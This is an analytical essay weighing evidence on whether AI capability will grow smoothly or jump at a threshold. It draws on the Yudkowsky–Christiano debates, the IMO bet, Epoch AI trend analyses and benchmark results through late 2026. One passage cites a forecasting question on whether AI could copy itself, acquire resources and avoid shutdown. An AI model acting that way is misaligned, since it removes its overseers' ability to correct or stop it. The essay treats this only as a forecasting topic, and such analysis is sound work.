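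Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo ran into this difficulty in online conversations in 2021. They began by discussing how hard it would be to make powerful AI safe, and soon turned to what capable minds must be like. Yudkowsky thought that any system able to solve really hard problems has to search for plans that bring about particular outcomes, and that this kind of thinking is much the same whatever the problem is. Ngo thought AI might become very good at science, or at answering questions, without pursuing goals of its own in any general way.

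Their disagreement matters for the shape of AI progress as well as for safety, because an AI that acquired the single kind of thinking Yudkowsky proposes could improve at all hard problems together.

Ngo wanted to know what Yudkowsky's theory had predicted in advance. Yudkowsky compared it to the laws of thermodynamics, which let a physicist reject a perpetual motion machine without finding the faulty part. The comparison explains his confidence, but physicists' confidence is based on a great many successful predictions about engines and gases. It was useful that the two men located their disagreement quite precisely, but it was over another abstract claim that they couldn't check.

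The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more formal version, though on a different question. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. The concerned group were experts on the subject, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Together they looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most.

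The concerned group's final median forecast was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants estimated that the answer to one of their top questions would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty.

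The collaboration did show that the two groups disagreed less about the long run. The sceptics' median probability that AI would do humanity very severe harm within the next thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their original disagreement was therefore about timing. That is useful to know, but it suggests that even patient, well-informed people shouldn't expect a few years of evidence to settle such a disagreement.

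### How good is anyone at judging such arguments?

All of these methods rely on people being able to tell a good argument from a bad one. Decent evidence suggests they can when the question has a known answer. Karvetski, Stone and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of written arguments and asked which was better reasoned. Experts chose the argument for the more accurate solution 74% of the time and novices 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

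These figures also give a rough idea of how much an expert's opinion could shift a probability. An expert who is right 74% of the time is about 2.9 times as likely to prefer the right side as the wrong one, which is the likelihood ratio. If such an expert read the best arguments for and against a discontinuity and preferred the case for it, someone who had thought a discontinuity 10% likely should raise that to about 24%. If a novice made the same judgment, they should raise it to 15%. This assumes that experts are as accurate about the future of AI as about problems with known solutions, which is optimistic.

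When the answer is unknown, researchers can only check whether judges agree. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues come closest to testing the kind of judgement this debate needs in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026). They collected 1,461 arguments against 560 positions in philosophy, decision theory, AI risk and other subjects, and rated how good each argument was without having to decide whether the position was true. Their raters agreed with one another more closely than AI models agreed with them, but the ratings are noisy enough that an ideal judge would score only about 85 out of 100. One researcher rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a high score mostly means agreeing with that person.

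The index also includes a test of whether an AI's probabilities are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't assign a higher probability to the claim that a simple core exists and causes a jump than to the claim that a simple core exists. Failing such a test is a good reason to distrust a person's or an AI's probabilities, but passing it is only a weak reason to trust them, because consistent beliefs can still be wrong.

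The best model in August 2026 scored 73.6 on the whole index, and Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91. AI may therefore become a useful judge of arguments fairly soon, but progress so far may be mainly on the easier cases. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model trained on expert ratings that improved mostly at recognising poor critiques, many of which other models had written. The arguments for and against a discontinuity still in circulation have mostly survived years of criticism, so a judge would have to be good at assessing stronger arguments.

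Judging research proposals is a related task, and people find it hard. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an AI model wrote proposals for AI safety research and experienced researchers scored them. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement rose to 68% for the judgements they felt strongly confident about.

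For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that human researchers agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and most models did about as well as chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the scores are too imprecise to rank the models.

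The comparison somewhat favors the humans. In the comments on *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers could talk to each other and the models couldn't. A co-author agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which isn't long enough to form a considered opinion.

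Researchers can also test a research proposal by carrying it out, and those who have watched many projects succeed and fail have had a chance to learn from them. Nobody has had that chance with arguments about intelligence and AI takeoff, because nobody has watched several AGIs arrive. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, since without them we can't tell whose judgement to trust. Even if experts on takeoff agree with each other, they may share the same mistake.

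The discussions in *TASTE* did have one encouraging effect. They increased researchers' agreement with the other pair, who hadn't taken part in the conversation, so people weren't simply giving in to whoever they were talking to. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal. People in this debate probably often misread each other too, because they use words like "core", "general" and "threshold" to mean different things. Two people who disagree about whether intelligence has a simple core could start by each writing down what they think the other means by "core".

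## What did each side predict, and what has happened?

People who expect intelligence to arrive suddenly should predict different things along the way from people who expect it to arrive gradually, so their arguments can be tested by comparing their predictions with what happened. The predictions need to be in writing because memory is unreliable. In 2021, Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. Forecasts on the websites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus were both about 65% just before the match, though he may have had other forecasters in mind. AlphaGo's win still came sooner than Bostrom projected in 2014, when he wrote that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate.

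### Looking for something to bet on

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano spent an evening looking for a question on which their views led to different forecasts. Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in one industry after another. He thought that by the time AI contributed as much as people did, its impact would take about a year to double, not a few weeks.

Yudkowsky was confident mainly about what happens once AI is far beyond people. He compared the period before that to turbulence on the way out of the atmosphere. He also doubted that anyone could measure overall AI progress, and asked what the vertical axis on a graph of it would be. Christiano suggested revenue, or the computing power needed to do a fixed task, but Yudkowsky didn't think either was obviously relevant.

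Economic forecasts did little to settle the disagreement, because Yudkowsky expected regulation to stop AI from transforming the economy before AI became dangerous. Christiano thought the world economy would very likely grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, while Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve. But Yudkowsky could win a bet on this only if the world ended before such a year.

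Christiano also guessed that income from the programming assistant Codex would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. A forecast this broad is hard to refute, but it also deserves little credit. Someone who gives ten outcomes a 10% chance each will never be badly wrong, but will have given the actual outcome only a fifth of the probability that a person who put 50% on it did.

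Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of about eightfold in early 2026. This revenue comes from far more than programming assistants, so it doesn't directly test Christiano's guess. It grew much faster than he had in mind, but it didn't stagnate for a long time and then leap. This pattern of growth was perhaps one and a half times as probable on his view as on the view that AI's usefulness moves in jumps.

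The sharpest disagreement that evening was about investment. Christiano expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, with revenue probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* reports that five companies had made future commitments on that scale by October 2026, though these include leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Revenue is still far lower. The result favours Christiano, perhaps by three to one, but mostly on economics, since Yudkowsky had doubted the investment because of regulation rather than the nature of intelligence.

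Christiano told Yudkowsky that he could accept a disagreement with no observable consequences before the end, but that in that case Yudkowsky shouldn't claim his worldview had made great predictions.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one bet, on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the world's best school students try to solve six problems over two days. Christiano published the terms in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under contest conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years.

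Yudkowsky therefore thought a gold medal was twice as likely as Christiano did, and Christiano agreed to give him one bit of credit for it, where a bit is a factor of two. If no AI won gold, Christiano would get only an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, a ratio of about 1.1.

Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on the slow, smooth scaling of machine learning. These figures imply that he gave gold about a 13% chance if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% if it wasn't. They also imply that a failure to win gold should have lowered his 30% only to about 28%.

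Christiano nevertheless thought the bet provided little evidence about "deep facts about intelligence". There was almost no trend in theorem proving to extrapolate, and few companies had invested in it, so his arguments for continuity didn't apply with much force. He and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods. Yudkowsky stressed that he had first offered several events that seemed more likely under Christiano's view than his own, including the world economy doubling over any four-year period before the world ended and somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single model.

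In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI had solved five of the six problems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold, using general-purpose LLMs without outside tools. Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Neither AI solved the sixth problem, the hardest under his rules, so his 4% forecast fared better.

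Before the contest, Christiano had explained part of his error in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He thought he had overestimated how hard the problems were, as people often do in fields they know well. But he said the main reason the forecast looked bad was that AI's progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had thought that if an AI won gold, it would probably be a more traditional theorem prover, in a year when four correct solutions were enough.

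A gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) required five correct solutions, but the problems were unusually easy, apart from the last. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Google's system had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest in May. Epoch AI concluded that the medal showed greater reliability, since the models got only one attempt at each proof, but no new kind of ability. Before the contest, it had warned in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* that a gold medal could mean very different things depending on the problems.

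*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* takes the result more seriously, because the methods were general and might improve reasoning in other subjects. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 suggest this was right. They also mean the medal was a good sign of how quickly AI would advance, whether or not it was evidence of a sudden jump.

Yudkowsky gave gold twice the probability that Christiano did, but the result was a much weaker test of their theories than that difference suggests. Google had scored 28 points the year before, though with more time, so AI had reached a lower level before it reached gold. Christiano had also said in 2022 that bronze or silver wouldn't surprise him. A likelihood ratio of about 1.3 in favour of a discontinuity seems more reasonable than the 2.3 implied by how far Christiano had planned to change his mind. After the result, a commenter on the bet wrote that they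 had lost track of which underlying models had produced the disagreement.

### Did reasoning models break the trend?

Trends across many tests are better evidence than one contest. A smooth trend is evidence against the version of the case for a jump in which new methods often bring large gains, making AI progress jumpy throughout. It is hardly any evidence against the version in which progress can look ordinary until AI reaches some threshold and then jumps.

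Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of AI ability. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier results, used it to predict the later ones, then added another result and repeated this. They judged the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months. This is a fairer test than comparing how well the curves fit past results, because a flexible curve can fit almost any set of past results.

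Three measures showed acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks; a combination of several mathematics tests; and the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

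The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to write working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI points out that developers hadn't concentrated on this kind of task, while they can train models on mathematics and programming by checking answers automatically. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

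In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the analysis of its index and found that the leading models had gained 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 a year afterwards. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the new trend line was about 4.7 points above the old one, or nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 the gap was about 18 points, or nearly three years of progress at that rate. The step in rate in the first section's table also looked small at first.

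Yudkowsky could reasonably count this as a new method breaking a trend. Christiano could reply that progress has accelerated, as he expected, since several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the data almost as well as the two lines. The acceleration is perhaps one and a half times as probable if progress is jumpy as if it is smooth. But the acceleration doesn't look like the discovery of a single core of intelligence, which should have improved WeirdML scores too. That one flat result is somewhat more probable if developers were training particular skills, but the difference is small because the record is short.

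### Waves and tides

METR's results also suggest that AI might learn whole groups of tasks quite suddenly. The models it tested succeed much less often as tasks get longer, so a small improvement may take a model from failing to succeeding at all tasks of a certain length. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern a crashing wave. In a rising tide, success depends only weakly on length, and better models improve at short and long tasks together.

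To find out which pattern holds for ordinary work, they turned more than 6,000 tasks from an American government database of occupations into about 12,000 specific assignments. They gave each assignment to five of 41 language models. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations on a scale from 1 to 9, where a score of 7 meant that a manager could use the work without edits.

The models reached that standard 60% of the time. When a task took people ten times as long, success fell by only about 7 percentage points. If the effect of length had been ten times as strong, the same increase would have cut success from 60% to about 9%. Models from 2025 succeeded more often than earlier ones on tasks of every length, and their success fell with length at almost the same rate. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter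 of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

The two studies used different tasks, so both patterns may be real. METR used mostly programming and research tasks with definite answers, where one mistake can ruin everything that follows. Mertens and colleagues had workers judge the output, and a worker can accept a report despite a weak paragraph. They also used GPT-4 to exclude tasks on which an LLM seemed unlikely to save much time, so their sample omits some of the work where a missing ability would matter most.

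The smooth gains are about twice as likely if progress in ordinary work is continuous as if it comes in jumps. They are almost as likely on the late-threshold view as on the continuous one, because Yudkowsky expected AI to do useful things before the threshold, and the data end in 2025.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with alarming abilities in computer security. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, the scores of the company's leading models had been rising by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead.

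AI Impacts counts a jump only if it equals at least ten years of progress, which here would be 136 points. On Epoch AI's similar scale, the leading models gained about 36 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A model could therefore repeat those three years of progress in one step and still not qualify. The five-month lead was small by historical standards, but a ten-year threshold is very demanding for a technology that improves this fast.

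Estimates of the change in speed depend heavily on where the new trend starts. Anthropic calculated that progress became 1.9 times as fast if the trend started with Claude Opus 4.5. If it started with Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, progress became 4.3 times as fast, but that figure comes almost entirely from one model.

Todd considers four explanations. The result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power, which it couldn't keep increasing at the same rate. AI might be learning general skills for long tasks, or it might be speeding up Anthropic's research. He finds the first two most plausible. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Todd thinks the true figure is closer to 1.6. Because research also needs computing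 power, that would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

He also named signs to watch for, including whether the next one or two big models would be above the trend on the index. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old line, or less than a month ahead. This is weak evidence, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and came too soon to benefit much from it. Later results are more informative. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5 was half a point above the line in June, though Epoch AI used that model to fit the line. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, released in July, were each about 2 points below it.

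A model five months ahead of its trend is perhaps 1.5 times as likely if progress comes in jumps as if it is continuous. Later models returned to the trend, which favours continuous progress about as strongly, so the two observations together should hardly change anyone's mind.

### The models of autumn 2026

If Epoch AI's trend line continued, a new record in early December 2026 would probably be about 169, with a 90% chance of falling between 165 and 175. A score near 180 would challenge the trend much more seriously than Mythos Preview's did.

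Scores on other tests have risen very quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its unfamiliar environments and the leading models scored below 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. He gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

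A score can rise from 1% to 79% in eight months without a jump in the underlying ability. Suppose the ratio of points won to points lost slightly more than doubles every month. A score of 1% then becomes 16% after four months, 46% after six and 79% after eight. The score rises fastest near 50%, even though the underlying improvement is steady. ARC Prize also designed the test around things AI did badly. Scores on a new benchmark chosen this way will start near zero, so any improvement will look abrupt.

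The speed is still greater than many people would have expected, and learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment is much closer to general intelligence than recalling facts. The result might be 1.5 times as probable if progress is jumpy as if it is gradual. It also counts against the view that today's AI can't handle new problems and that a threshold separates it from systems that can.

The Remote Labor Index tracks economic value more closely by measuring how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best AI scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two leading models released earlier that autumn. The score nearly doubled between models released a couple of months apart, but it was still well below 100%, and companies had already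 been able to use and sell the weaker models. This is also only slight evidence that progress is jumpy.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported that its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

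A steady index is evidence against an intelligence explosion already under way, perhaps by three to one. It helps much less in choosing between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano expects AI to speed up its own development gradually, so he should expect the line to bend upwards at some point. Yudkowsky can expect a straight line until shortly before the threshold.

### "The threshold hasn't been reached yet"

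Defenders of a late threshold can give this reply to almost every result above. It is sometimes reasonable, as when physicists give it about a subcritical nuclear pile, because they can calculate the threshold without waiting for a runaway reaction.

The reply is also fair if the person making it said beforehand what to expect in the meantime. Yudkowsky told Christiano in 2021 that he would be only mildly surprised if AI was a pretty big deal in ten years without any "crazy AGI", so he didn't invent the distinction to explain away the trends of 2026.

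The claim that AI will jump ahead at some threshold can't be tested if the only sign of the threshold is the jump itself. Suppose someone says that AI will jump ahead when it acquires real understanding, and concludes after each new model that it lacks real understanding because it didn't jump ahead. No result short of a takeover could then count against the theory. Ruthenis and Byrnes partly avoided this problem by naming things LLMs wouldn't do, and the results in mathematics have already counted against some of their claims.

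On this reply's reasoning, smooth progress below the threshold doesn't count against the theory, but then surprising advances below the threshold, such as AlphaGo and GPT-3, don't count much for it either. Yudkowsky cited both as refutations of Hanson's expectation of smooth, specialised progress. They may refute it, but they can't show that a later threshold exists.

Even if someone doesn't say where the threshold for a jump lies, they should think a jump less likely as AI passes the places where the threshold might have been. Suppose they divide the distance from the AI of 2021 to full AGI into ten stages, give a jump a 50% chance, and think it equally likely at any stage. If AI passes six stages without a jump, their probability should fall to 29%, and after nine it should fall to 9%. If they are certain that any jump would come in the last stage, their probability should stay at 50% until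 then. That position is coherent, but they need a reason for choosing the last stage other than the absence of a jump in the first nine.

People who expect continuous progress can also explain away a sudden jump. Yudkowsky complained that after any sudden takeoff, somebody could look back and find an earlier system that had some of the same technology. And when progress departs from a straight trend line, forecasters can fit an accelerating curve instead and call the whole record continuous. Christiano's claim is more specific. He says that if an AI can improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier there must have been one that could do it in a month. An earlier program with 90% of the same code would not be enough to satisfy that claim.

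He also named results that would count against him, including total investment in AI research jumping from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year, and the world economy growing by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. The table adds other possible tests. Its percentages are rough guesses at how probable each result would be on each view, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

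| Possible result | If progress is continuous | If a threshold lies ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AI at least doubles the speed of AI research for a year or more before making it ten times as fast | 80% | 20% |
| A model gets two years ahead of Epoch AI's trend with no matching rise in computing power, and later models stay there | 5% | 25% |
| Developers give AI reliable long-term memory, and its general abilities stay close to the earlier trend | 80% | 50% |
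| World economic growth goes from under 10% one year to 50% the next | 5% | 15% |

The speed of AI research is probably the most useful of these to measure, since people should be able to see the result before AI transforms the economy. For the test to be fair, companies would have to agree on what counts as twice the speed and publish their measurements while the answer was still in doubt.
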